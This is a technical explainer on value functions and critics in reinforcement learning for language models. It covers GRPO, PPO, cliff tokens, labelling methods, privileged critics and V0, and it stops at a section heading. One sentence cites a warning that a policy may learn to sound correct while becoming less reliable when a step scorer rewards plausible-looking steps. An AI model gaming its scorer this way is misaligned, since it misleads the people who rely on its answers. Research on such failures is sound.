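# Value functions as a guide for training and reasoning in large language models

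## What a value function is and why learning only from finished answers is costly

A value function predicts, from a position partway through a task, how well the task will end. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score and learns to favour actions that scored well. Chess programs have used this idea for decades, giving each board position a number that estimates who will win. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the position is a partly written answer, and the value function estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right.

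Most published recipes for training reasoning models don't use a value function. The model writes many complete answers to each problem, and developers check the final results and train it to make everything in the successful answers more likely. This method is simple and has produced very capable models, but it uses a lot of computation to get each small piece of information, which is why researchers keep proposing value functions. An accurate value function would show which of an answer's ten thousand tokens helped, during training, and which approach to drop while the model is working on a new problem.

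### Policy, prefix and value

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard terms of reinforcement learning to text. The language model is the policy. Given any text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a token to a prefix is deterministic, so the only randomness is in which token the policy picks. A rollout is one complete response, from the first token to the last. The policy receives the outcome reward R once, at the end of the rollout. In mathematics, R is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. In programming, R depends on whether the code passes a set of tests.

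Three quantities build on this:

V(s) = E[ R | prefix s ]

Q(s, a) = E[ R | prefix s, then token a ]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

E is the average over all the ways the policy might continue from there. V is the value function, Q is the action value, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better token a is than what the policy would do on average at that point. When the reward is pass or fail, V(s) is the probability of ending with a pass. V depends on the policy, so the same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 under a strong model and 0.1 under a weak one, and the value changes as training changes the model.

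In text generation, adding a token has a deterministic result and no reward comes before the end, so Q(s, a) equals V of the longer prefix. A token's advantage is therefore the change in the probability of success when that token is added. The advantages along a rollout sum to R − V(prompt), because the intermediate values cancel. If the model solves a problem 31% of the time, the advantages sum to 0.69 for a correct answer and −0.31 for an incorrect one. The dispute over value functions is about how to divide this credit or blame among the tokens, and how much computation that takes.

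### One solution, measured at every token

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured these changes directly by cutting a written solution after every token, having the model finish it 64 times from each cut, and counting the correct endings. One problem was to find the sum of the distinct prime divisors of A, where A is the sum of the positive divisors of 500. A is 1092, which factors as 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, so the answer is 2 + 3 + 7 + 13 = 25. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, reached 1092 but factored it as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 in place of the 3. The model could still reach the right answer until it wrote the incorrect 7, after which most continuations failed. Its own solution ended at 22.

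A success probability can also climb back. On the first problem of the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, a solution by the model Qwen3-4B went through these stages on its way to a correct answer:

| Stretch of the solution | Success probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First sharp drop, at a single token | 0.69 → 0.34 | −0.35 |
| Text between the drops | 0.34 → 0.44 | +0.10 |
| Second sharp drop, at a single token | 0.44 → 0.16 | −0.28 |
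| The model writes "But wait" and starts to correct its arithmetic | 0.16 → 0.80 | +0.64 |
| Rest of the solution, ending in the right answer | 0.80 → 1 | +0.20 |

Neither drop occurred at the actual error, a miscalculated 443. The chance of a correct answer can therefore fall sharply at a token other than the one containing the mistake.

An estimate from 64 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.06, so Ko and colleagues called a token a "cliff token" only if the estimate dropped there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise, which in practice meant at least 0.18. To test whether the cliffs mattered, they restarted failed solutions just before and just after the first cliff token. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when restarted before the token and 23% of the time when restarted after it.

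The measurement needs far too much computation for everyday use. For 1,610 solutions, it took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per solution. A value model is a substitute that needs much less computation. It is a neural network that takes a prefix as input and estimates V or Q in a single pass, but the estimate can be wrong.

### Learning without a value model

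Training can sidestep the question of where credit belongs by giving every token in a response the same amount. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does this. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it and used it for its R1 reasoning model, and the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the formula. For each question the policy writes a group of G responses, and response i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

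Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in response i in proportion to Aᵢ. The group's mean serves as a rough estimate of V(prompt), the expected result on this question.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token in the two correct responses gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token in the six wrong ones gets −0.58. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO normally trains a value model, called a critic, and uses it to calculate a separate advantage for each token, usually with generalized advantage estimation. GRPO saves the computation needed for a critic but uses more on sampling,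 because it generates many more responses per prompt. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), links this larger number to the fact that GRPO's advantage only compares a response with others to the same prompt.

Giving every token in a response equal credit often rewards the wrong tokens. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft researchers studied a problem that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 31% of the time. They drew 529 new completions after each token of one solution to estimate the chance of success from that point. The word "negative", which the model picked with probability 0.31, made success likely. Later the model picked "(a)", with probability 0.12, over the much more likely "(b)", and put the answer at risk again. If that solution enters training as a success, a method that rewards the whole response will reinforce "(a)" along with everything else,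 and strongly, because unlikely tokens get the largest updates. The researchers were worried about direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of whole answers, but GRPO has the same effect because it gives every token equal credit.

These errors do average out, but only over many rollouts. A harmful token appears more often in failures than in successes, so its average credit is negative and the policy gradually becomes less likely to produce it. However, a single pass-or-fail result has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when the odds are near even, and averaging n results reduces that only by a factor of the square root of n. If a token changes the success probability by one percentage point, it would take about 5,000 rollouts with the token and 5,000 without it just for the effect to equal its standard error. No existing value model is accurate enough to avoid this, but one that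 estimated V to within a fraction of a percentage point would show the same effect in one rollout.

### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO's formula comes to zero divided by zero. Standard implementations, the one in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) among them, then set every advantage to zero, and the group gives the policy no push from the reward at all. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a "silent group", a term from *ThinkPrior* (2026), is

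pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

DeepSeek used G = 16 for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained by reinforcement learning alone. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in about 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85), and those groups don't change the policy. Just as many groups are wasted on a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time, because all 16 answers are correct.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a worse case. Under one prompt, a model with about a billion parameters solved 0.08% of grade-school maths problems, often because it wrote the answer tags with nothing between them. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no success. Changing the prompt alone raised the rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would give a training signal. A value model would have helped little, because training it on the first run's rollouts would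 have taught it to predict failure everywhere.

Even mixed groups differ in how much they teach. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) contains a short derivation. Call the direction that makes a response more likely its gradient. If k of G responses are correct, the GRPO update equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and the average gradient of the wrong ones, where

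σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

is the standard deviation of the rewards. With one success in sixteen, σ is 0.24. With eight it is 0.5. A lone success therefore moves the policy about half as far as an even split would for the same contrast between right and wrong.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 responses per problem from a small maths model and selected 190 problems that the model either always or never solved. These problems gave no contrast between right and wrong answers, so the main influence on the policy was the KL penalty, a term that holds the model close to its starting version, and training on them left the model mostly unchanged.

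### How much a grade can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any method can learn from such results. A pass-or-fail grade with success probability p carries, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The maximum is therefore one bit, at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is 0.08, and very lopsided: the rare success is worth 6.6 bits and each of the expected failures about 0.014. Sixteen responses to such a problem carry at most 1.3 bits between them, however many pages they run to.

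*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares learning from finished answers with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token provides about three bits of information for most of pre-training, but less than 0.0001 bits in a reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens. An agent that uses a million tokens on a long task gets less than one bit in total.

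Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used a technique that freezes a network and trains a small add-on instead. For reinforcement learning on maths, the smallest possible add-on to Llama-3.1-8B, with about three million parameters, did as well as training the whole network. We would expect this if each sample provides at most one bit, because a run of 10,000 problems with 32 samples each would then provide at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million rollouts used to train R1-Zero (10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 responses each) provided at most 5.3 million bits.

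The implications of this are less clear. Ord points out that a ceiling on information is not a measure of learning, that graders can sometimes give partial credit, and that some bits are worth far more to a user than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that labels itself speculative, builds on the last point. Reinforcement learning often brings large gains within tens of steps, while fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well, even though it supplies a signal at every token. The essay argues that this is because nearly all of pre-training's bits concern something other than the task, whereas the single bit from a grade is entirely about the task. It adds that people have tried value functions in language models and that plain GRPO-style training has outperformed them.

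Both arguments can be right. A few bits of relevant information are enough when the model is already close to solving a problem, but too little when successes are rare and rollouts are long, as in the tasks developers now want to train on.

A value model learns from the same pass/fail grades as GRPO, so it gets no extra information from the grader, but it reuses those grades. Its weights summarize many earlier rollouts on similar problems, and it can apply that summary to a new prefix, whereas GRPO computes its baseline from scratch for each group.

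### Many samples at inference

Trained models can also rely on complete samples when answering new questions. In a majority vote, the model writes N full answers and the most common final result is selected. This needs no scorer, but the results have to be comparable, so voting works better for numerical answers than for essays. In best-of-N, the model also writes N full answers, but a scorer rates each one and keeps the highest-rated.

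*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with best-of-N, where a scorer picks one answer, using eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Majority voting averaged 66.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks. At least one of the eight answers was right in 74.7% of cases, so a perfect scorer would have gained 8.5 points over voting. The three scorers in the first trials reached only 64.4% to 65.5%, below the vote. Best-of-N therefore depends on the quality of its scorer, and Zhang and colleagues later got better results by filtering the training labels.

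Both methods generate N full answers, including those that went wrong in the first paragraph, and neither can return an answer that the policy did not write. At a 1% success rate, sixteen samples include a correct one only 15% of the time, which is also how often a GRPO group of that size provides a training signal. Voting succeeds even less often, because one correct answer among sixteen seldom wins. A value model makes it possible to abandon weak prefixes early and use the same token budget on better ones.

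### Scorers that resemble a value model

Several other kinds of model also score a language model's output, and papers use their names inconsistently. A reward model grades a finished response, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score replaces the outcome reward where no answer key exists. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues hold that it should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model should estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there. But some papers use "process reward model" to mean a value function, according to a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). The taxonomy in *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) separates value models from reward models and divides value models into models of V and models of Q.

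The difference matters because a valid step can still make a correct answer less likely. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives an example in which the model could clear the fractions from an equation either by cross-multiplying or by multiplying through by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but this model was more likely to reach the correct answer after cross-multiplying. A wrong step can also do little harm when the model is about to correct it.

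Zhang and colleagues tested how well scorers could find the first wrong step in a solution, using a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. Scorers trained on the success rates of continuations, which are in effect value labels, reached 40.2. A scorer trained on a smaller set of human judgements of each step reached 56.5. The difference suggests that a good prediction of whether a solution will end correctly is not much of a guide to where its mistake is.

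The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a step scorer rewards plausible-looking steps, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

A language model used as a judge is an ordinary model instructed to grade. When it grades a finished answer, it acts as a reward model. It can also estimate whether a partial answer will succeed, which is closer to a value, but its instructions don't tie that estimate to how often the particular policy writing the answer succeeds.

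### Sutskever's case and Patel's doubt

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made the case for value functions to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the usual training method, he explained, a model takes thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, someone grades it, and the grade becomes the training signal for every step. The model therefore learns nothing from a long task until the task is over. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game.

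Sutskever then applied this idea to reasoning. If a model explores a direction in a maths or programming problem and concludes after a thousand steps that it is unpromising, he said, it could get a learning signal at that point and apply it to its decision a thousand steps earlier to take that path. In terms of V, the dead end gets a low value, which can serve as a training target for the prefixes that led to it, a practice called bootstrapping. The choice to take that path then gets a negative advantage before there is any final answer. This depends on recognising the dead end, which is often harder in a proof than noticing a lost queen in chess. Sutskever acknowledged that the idea is more useful in some domains than in others.

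Patel objected that the intermediate values may be too hard to learn, because the space of possible rollouts is enormous and a model writing code will follow a wrong idea, then go back and change something. He cited DeepSeek's R1 paper, which lists this difficulty among the reasons for not using a critic. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said that learning the values might be difficult, but he fully expected value functions to be used in the future, if they weren't already.

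That reply expresses confidence without giving evidence, but the objection is not decisive either. V remains meaningful when a model can backtrack, since the 0.16 in the AIME solution already includes every continuation in which the model corrects itself. But backtracking does bring the values closer together, because a model that reliably repairs its mistakes succeeds from bad prefixes nearly as often as from good ones, and small differences are hard to learn from pass-or-fail labels. Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff token in 358 of their 1,610 solutions, and about a third of those 358 still reached the right answer. So a minority of solutions contain sharp drops for a value model to learn. However, their models had at most eight billion parameters, and the much longer chains of reasoning that DeepSeek had in mind could look quite different.

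Sutskever's forecast had not come true for published methods by mid-2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that training without a critic dominated and that bootstrapping remained largely unexplored, though they saw this as an opportunity for researchers.

Later in the interview, Patel suggested that people who use language models as judges might already have a kind of value function. Sutskever didn't address the comparison. He said that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but conceded that whatever they make possible "you can do without, just more slowly". In his view, the deeper problem was that models generalise much worse than people.

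Learning only from finished answers is slower, but how much slower depends heavily on the success rate. At a success rate of 0.08%, only about one in 157 groups of eight contains both right and wrong answers, so the model must generate some 1,250 responses to get one group it can learn from. At 50%, almost every group is mixed, and a critic can save much less compute. The critic also needs compute and memory. In common implementations it is about as large as the policy, and the hardware used to train and store it could have generated more rollouts instead.

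## Training a value model: labels, inputs and model size

A value model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the output layer, which gives a probability to each possible next token, with a new layer that outputs a single number. The network processes text from left to right, so one pass over a finished response produces an estimate of V at every token, each based only on the text up to that point. The copy retains much of what the language model learned about language and mathematics in pre-training, but the new output layer starts with random weights, so its outputs don't predict results until it is trained.

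Training a value model requires a label for each prefix, a number that the model's estimate should match. The ideal label would be the true V, but developers can only observe whether particular rollouts passed or failed.

### Where the labels come from

The label that takes the least compute is the final reward of the one rollout that passed through the prefix. If a 5,000-token response ends in the right answer, every prefix in it gets the label 1, and if it ends in a wrong answer, they all get 0. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) trained its critics this way. The labels are right on average, because many rollouts through the same prefix would succeed at a rate of V, its true value. But a long prefix almost never comes up twice, so it gets a single 0 or 1 even when its true value is 0.5. The network has to average out this noise across many similar prefixes. The 5,000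 labels from one response also help less than 5,000 independent labels would, since they all repeat the same reward.

Fresh rollouts give a less noisy label: the share of n new continuations that succeed, which is how Ko and colleagues found their cliff tokens. The standard error of that share is

√(V(1 − V) / n)

With a true value of 0.5 and eight continuations, the label's standard error is √(0.25 / 8), or about 0.18. In 71% of cases, three, four or five of the eight continuations will succeed. In the other 29%, the label will be wrong by at least 0.25. Comparing two prefixes is harder, because the difference between two such labels has a standard error of 0.25. If a reasoning step raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the change would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations from each prefix.

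Math-Shepherd, a 2023 scorer for mathematical reasoning, learned from labels of this kind. Its developers sampled several continuations from every step of a solution, so people no longer had to grade the steps by hand. They called Math-Shepherd a process reward model, though its labels make it a value model. The method suits short solutions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, note that one response from a DeepSeek reasoning model typically contains hundreds of line breaks, which earlier work used to separate steps. With 200 steps and eight continuations from each, labelling a single response would take 1,600 continuations.

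Fresh rollouts can also replace the value network, as in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), a version of PPO. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes K extra continuations, and their average reward serves as V. The step's advantage is V at its end minus V at its start, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations.

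Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on two maths models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, using school-level and competition problems. All the methods trained on 64 responses per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. VinePPO's updates were slower, but it beat both PPO and GRPO and reached their best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It did so despite noisy labels, because the estimates are unbiased for any K and their errors tend to cancel over many updates.

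*VinePPO* also compared PPO's critic with measured success rates. The critic's errors were systematic, and it ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance, even after an extensive search for good PPO settings. *VinePPO* therefore supports better credit assignment but gives little support for the usual method of training a critic to provide it. *Hista and Numca*, which introduces a benchmark for value estimates, similarly reports that PPO's critics drift towards a rough group average. Such estimates show how hard the problem is but little about how the current attempt is going, so they add almost nothing to GRPO's baseline.

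Bootstrapped labels come from the value model's own later estimates. This is legitimate in principle, because V at one token equals the average of V one token later. In practice developers blend estimates from many later points with the final reward R. For a prefix with D tokens left to write, the label is

(1 − λ) · [V(s₊₁) + λV(s₊₂) + … + λᴰ⁻² V(s₊D₋₁)] + λᴰ⁻¹ R

where s₊ₖ is the prefix k tokens later. At λ = 0 the label is just the next estimate, and at λ = 1 it is the final reward. Later estimates vary less than a pass-or-fail grade does, so the labels are less noisy. They are also what Sutskever's idea of learning from a dead end depends on.

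However, errors in the estimates carry over into the labels, and at the start of training the estimates come from random weights. The final reward's weight in the label also shrinks quickly with distance. At λ = 0.95, it is less than 10⁻²² for a prefix 1,000 tokens from the end, so that label consists almost entirely of the network's own estimates. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution, which is to train the critic with λ = 1 even when the policy's advantages use a lower λ. Both they and Venkatraman and colleagues did this, so current practice has largely returned to using the noisy but unbiased final reward as the label.

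### Tokens or steps

A value model can give an estimate after every token or only at the end of each step. Estimating per step makes sense when each label needs its own rollouts, as in VinePPO, because most tokens barely change the outcome. But this requires a rule for where a step ends. In a short solution to a school problem, a new line usually means a new step. In long reasoning, a model may start a new line in the middle of a thought, or abandon an approach and return to it much later. The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists the difficulty of defining a fine-grained step as an obstacle to scoring steps.

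A token-level value model estimates value at every token, so its users can get an estimate at any point in a rollout. Each token in a rollout gets the same final label, and one pass of the network produces all the estimates. Wang and colleagues built their model this way and published enough detail to follow the whole process.

### How Wang and colleagues built a value model from 2.5 million traces

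They started with 94,000 maths problems from OpenR1-Math, a public collection that its curators had already filtered for quality. They then removed problems that nobody could solve without browsing the web and problems whose answers a program couldn't check, which left 50,000.

For each problem, four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote a total of 14 solutions. Wang and colleagues cut each solution at four random points, and the smallest model wrote one continuation to the end from each cut. A program labelled each continuation by comparing its final answer with the known one. This gave 56 labelled continuations per problem, or 2.8 million altogether. The researchers then dropped the roughly 10% of problems for which all 56 had failed, because they considered these problems either faulty or too hard to be useful for training. About 2.5 million traces remained, with more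 than 30 billion tokens in total.

The larger models contributed variety, but the labels describe only the smallest model's success. If the 32-billion-parameter model wrote half a proof, the label records whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model could finish it. The loss covers only the tokens of the continuation because the smallest model wrote all of them, so its success can be predicted from any of those points. From an earlier token, the smallest model might have written something different and reached a different result.

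The final filter left only problems that the small model had solved at least once in 56 attempts. The value model therefore never trained on a problem with no recorded success, and it may be too optimistic about hopeless ones. The number of traces also slightly overstates the evidence. There are 2.5 million grades for 30 billion tokens, or about one per 12,000 tokens, and the grades come from only about 45,000 problems.

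The value model itself has 1.5 billion parameters. It doesn't predict a number directly. It divides its probability among three outcomes, which are a correct answer, a wrong answer, and a response that reaches the length limit before finishing. The probability of "correct" is V. Training uses cross-entropy, which for each token is

−ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred)

averaged over all tokens in the continuation. Separating wrong answers from unfinished ones makes sense for models like these, because as many as half of the small model's responses to competition problems hit the limit.

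PPO critics have usually used squared error instead, (V − R)². Both losses are lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same model, but they weight errors differently. Squared error penalizes a miss of 0.009 equally whatever the true probability is. Under cross-entropy, an estimate of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 adds nearly ninety times as much loss as an estimate of 0.491 when it is 0.5. Cross-entropy should therefore help on hard problems, where the difference between one success in a hundred and one in a thousand is large. When rewards can take many values, developers can sort them into bins, train the model to predict a probability for each bin, and use the probability-weighted average as the estimate.

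There is still little evidence that classification works better than squared error for training value functions in language models. Wang and colleagues base their choice of classification on earlier research. Venkatraman and colleagues saw a small improvement from it in early experiments and called for a more systematic study.

This value model had a fixed target because the model that wrote the continuations never changed. A critic in reinforcement learning has to follow a policy that changes with every update, and it has to be useful from the first update. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critics only 20 updates before the policy began to learn, to keep the number of rollouts close to GRPO's. They expect much longer pretraining on rollouts from varied policies to work better, and SAO, a method for training agents, is among those that have benefited from it. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*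 (2026) applies the idea to training on human preferences, where developers normally train a reward model and then train a critic on its scores. The paper argues that they may as well train the value model directly, because no new information about rewards arrives after they have collected the preferences.

### Measuring accuracy

A value model's training loss is hard to interpret because even a perfect model would have some loss when outcomes are random. Researchers therefore use other measures, but each can miss a different fault.

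Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the spread of the rewards:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Venkatraman and colleagues calculate explained variance (EV) over all the tokens in a batch. A score of zero means the critic explains no more than a constant would, and a negative score means it adds noise. When the critic serves only as a baseline, R − V is the advantage, so EV measures how much noise the critic removes from the advantages.

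With pass-or-fail rewards, a perfect value model usually scores below 1. If half the prefixes have a true value of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the true values a variance of 0.16, so the best possible score is 0.64. If every prefix has a true value of 0.5, the best possible score is zero. Scores from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable. A value model can also score well just by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot track how the chance of success changes during a single attempt. A constant error does not change the score, so a value model whose estimates are all 0.2 too high scores the same as one that is exactly right.

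Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the value model gives the better case the higher estimate. Random guessing scores 50%. A common version is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The result depends on the choice of pairs, because ranking prompts by difficulty is much easier than ranking two possible next steps in the same solution. PPO's critic failed at the harder task in the *VinePPO* tests.

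A value model is well calibrated if its estimates match actual success rates. For example, about 70% of prefixes with an estimate of 0.7 should succeed. Researchers can check this by sorting estimates into bins and comparing each bin's average estimate with its success rate, or by measuring the squared difference between estimates and measured success rates. A model can rank prefixes well and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every estimate leaves the order unchanged. It can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank prefixes, if it always predicts the average success rate.

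### Giving the critic the answer

A critic used only during training can take inputs that the policy must not receive, such as the reference answer, which makes a half-finished solution much easier to judge. Under one condition, giving the critic the answer neither leaks it into the policy nor distorts what the policy learns.

Venkatraman and colleagues state the condition as follows. Let h be the prefix, y the next token and z the extra information. The critic's estimate b(h, z) adds no bias to the policy gradient if z is independent of y given h, because then

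E[ b(h, z) · ∇ log π(y | h) | h ] = 0

where π(y | h) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The term ∇ log π(y | h) is the direction that makes token y more likely. Averaged over all the tokens the policy might choose, these directions cancel, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Multiplying them by a number that doesn't depend on the choice can't change that. The critic's estimate therefore affects how noisy the gradient is, but not where it points on average.

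A reference answer meets the condition because it was fixed before the policy generated anything. Other responses to the same prompt, and their rewards, also meet it if the policy generated them independently. The response's own later tokens, its reward and any feedback on it do not, because they can all depend on y. For example, if the critic received the response's final reward, its estimate would always equal R, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

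Venkatraman and colleagues also recorded the critic's estimates for each rollout before training the critic on it, so that the rollout's reward could not influence those estimates through training. The guarantee of an unbiased gradient applies when advantages are based on the final reward (λ = 1). When advantages are bootstrapped from the critic's later estimates (λ < 1), errors in the critic can bias the gradient whatever inputs the critic receives.

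They tested these "privileged" critics with a four-billion-parameter policy on three kinds of task. In Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn, the critic received the solved grid. In Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, it received the correct answer. In CodeIO, which asks for a program's output or for an input that would produce a given output, it received the policy's three other responses to the same prompt and their rewards.

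| Task | Ordinary critic against group average | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, 8 responses per prompt | Better | Best, by a small margin |
| Reasoning Gym, 1 response per prompt | No group to average | Better than the ordinary critic |
| CodeIO, 4 responses per prompt | Slightly worse | Best |
| Sudoku, 4 responses per prompt | Worse | Best, with the largest gain over the ordinary critic |

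The privileged critics also had higher explained variance on every task, and the gains in explained variance and reward were both largest in Sudoku. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution, while a critic given the solved grid only has to compare the two grids. The solved grid adds no information in principle, because the puzzle already determines it, but it saves the critic that work. The CodeIO result may be more useful in practice, because other responses are available even when there is no answer key.

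The comparison with GRPO's group average is less reliable because it accounts for rollouts but not hardware. Each critic used two extra machines with eight H200 processors apiece, which doubled the hardware in the grouped Reasoning Gym runs. The scores are rewards during training, averaged over two or three runs. The comparison between the two kinds of critic is fairer because both had the same hardware and settings.

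Other researchers have also given critics hidden information. Wei and colleagues gave their critic reference solutions in maths, and the grading tests and target state in computer-terminal tasks. BPCO, a recipe for stable critics, uses hidden information too. These critics can't guide the policy on a new problem because the answer isn't available, so a value model for use at inference has to use the prefix alone.

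### Predicting from the policy's record

An ordinary critic stores information about the policy in its weights, so it becomes slightly out of date whenever the policy changes. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts that information in the input instead. Its value model, also called V0, takes a new prompt and a list of 256 prompts that the policy has already tried, each marked as a pass or a fail. It outputs the probability that the policy will solve the new prompt. When the policy changes, developers replace the list and keep the same weights.

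V0 has three parts. A frozen embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A small adapter, the only part that needs training, converts these numbers into a table with fixed columns. TabPFN, an existing network for making predictions from small tables, then treats the 256 past results as known rows and predicts the missing result for the new prompt.

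Some policies are much stronger than others, so V0 could reduce its loss just by estimating the policy's overall strength and ignoring the prompt. To prevent this, its designers added a ranking loss, which compares a prompt the policy solved with one it failed. Both prompts come with the same record, so whatever the policy's overall strength adds to their scores cancels out. In a test, the ranking loss alone gave an AUC of 0.578, cross-entropy alone gave 0.686, and the two together gave 0.705.

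The training data came from GRPO runs on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with about 247 checkpoints saved for each model. The researchers estimated each true success rate from ten rollouts. The main baseline was an ordinary value model that was as large as the policy and was trained further at every step. Other baselines included a reward model with 72 billion parameters that scored the prompt, and a simple average over the 64 most similar prompts tried recently. The table gives the AUC in two tests. The standard test covers the first pass through the training data, and V0's own training could have included the same prompts in the records of earlier versions of the policy. For the strict test, the researchers kept the test prompts out of training entirely.

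| Policy | Ordinary value model, standard test | V0, standard test | Ordinary value model, strict test | V0, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.708 | 0.887 | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.731 | 0.893 | 0.512 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.637 | 0.883 | 0.527 | 0.693 |

V0 did best in every comparison in the table. The large reward model, which has no information about the policy, reached only 0.54 to 0.66 in the standard test. V0's scores fell from almost 0.9 in the standard test to around 0.7 on new prompts, which suggests that much of its accuracy in the standard test came from having seen the same prompts before. The lower scores are therefore the better guide to how it would do on a new problem. The ordinary value model did little better than chance on new prompts, so it seems to have mostly memorized which problems were hard. V0 was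 also better calibrated on new prompts, with a mean squared error of about 0.14 to 0.17 against 0.27 to 0.58.

V0 estimates value only at the prompt, before the policy has written a token (state zero, hence the name). This is enough to decide how many rollouts to give a problem or which of several models should answer a question, but not to find where a solution went wrong. A planned extension would estimate value at individual tokens, but a record of past results is much less informative about a half-written proof than about a prompt.

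### Smaller critics

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) examines how much smaller than the policy a critic can be. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, though by less than a full-size critic did. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed, while a 4-billion-parameter one worked.

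Liu and colleagues found that two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each succeeded where a single critic of that size had failed. Averaging several predictors usually reduces error, but only if they make different errors, and two critics that start from the same pre-trained model and learn from the same data end up almost identical. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the responses to each prompt between the two critics, so that both trained on every problem but learned from different attempts at it. Adding more critics helped little, but using larger critics kept improving the results.

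The savings were modest. Peak memory was about 20% lower than with ordinary PPO, and each training step was about 20 seconds shorter, out of roughly 800. The best version, with two 4-billion-parameter critics, beat GRPO by about three points on average across four maths benchmarks. Part of that gain may come from two other changes. The method skips updates at tokens where the critics' estimates differ least, and stops encouraging exploration where they differ most. Splitting the responses also requires several per prompt, and 32 worked best, so the method loses one of the main advantages of a critic, the ability to work with a single rollout.

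Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replace the separate critic with a baseline predicted from the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it already computes while writing. Shan, Zhong and colleagues, in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue by contrast that a single pass through a network may be too limited a computation to express some value functions, and propose critics that reason in text before giving an estimate. Their argument is plausible, since a half-finished proof is hard to judge at a glance. But such a critic would need far more computation per estimate and would hardly be practical at every token.

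## Turning value estimates into credit for each token

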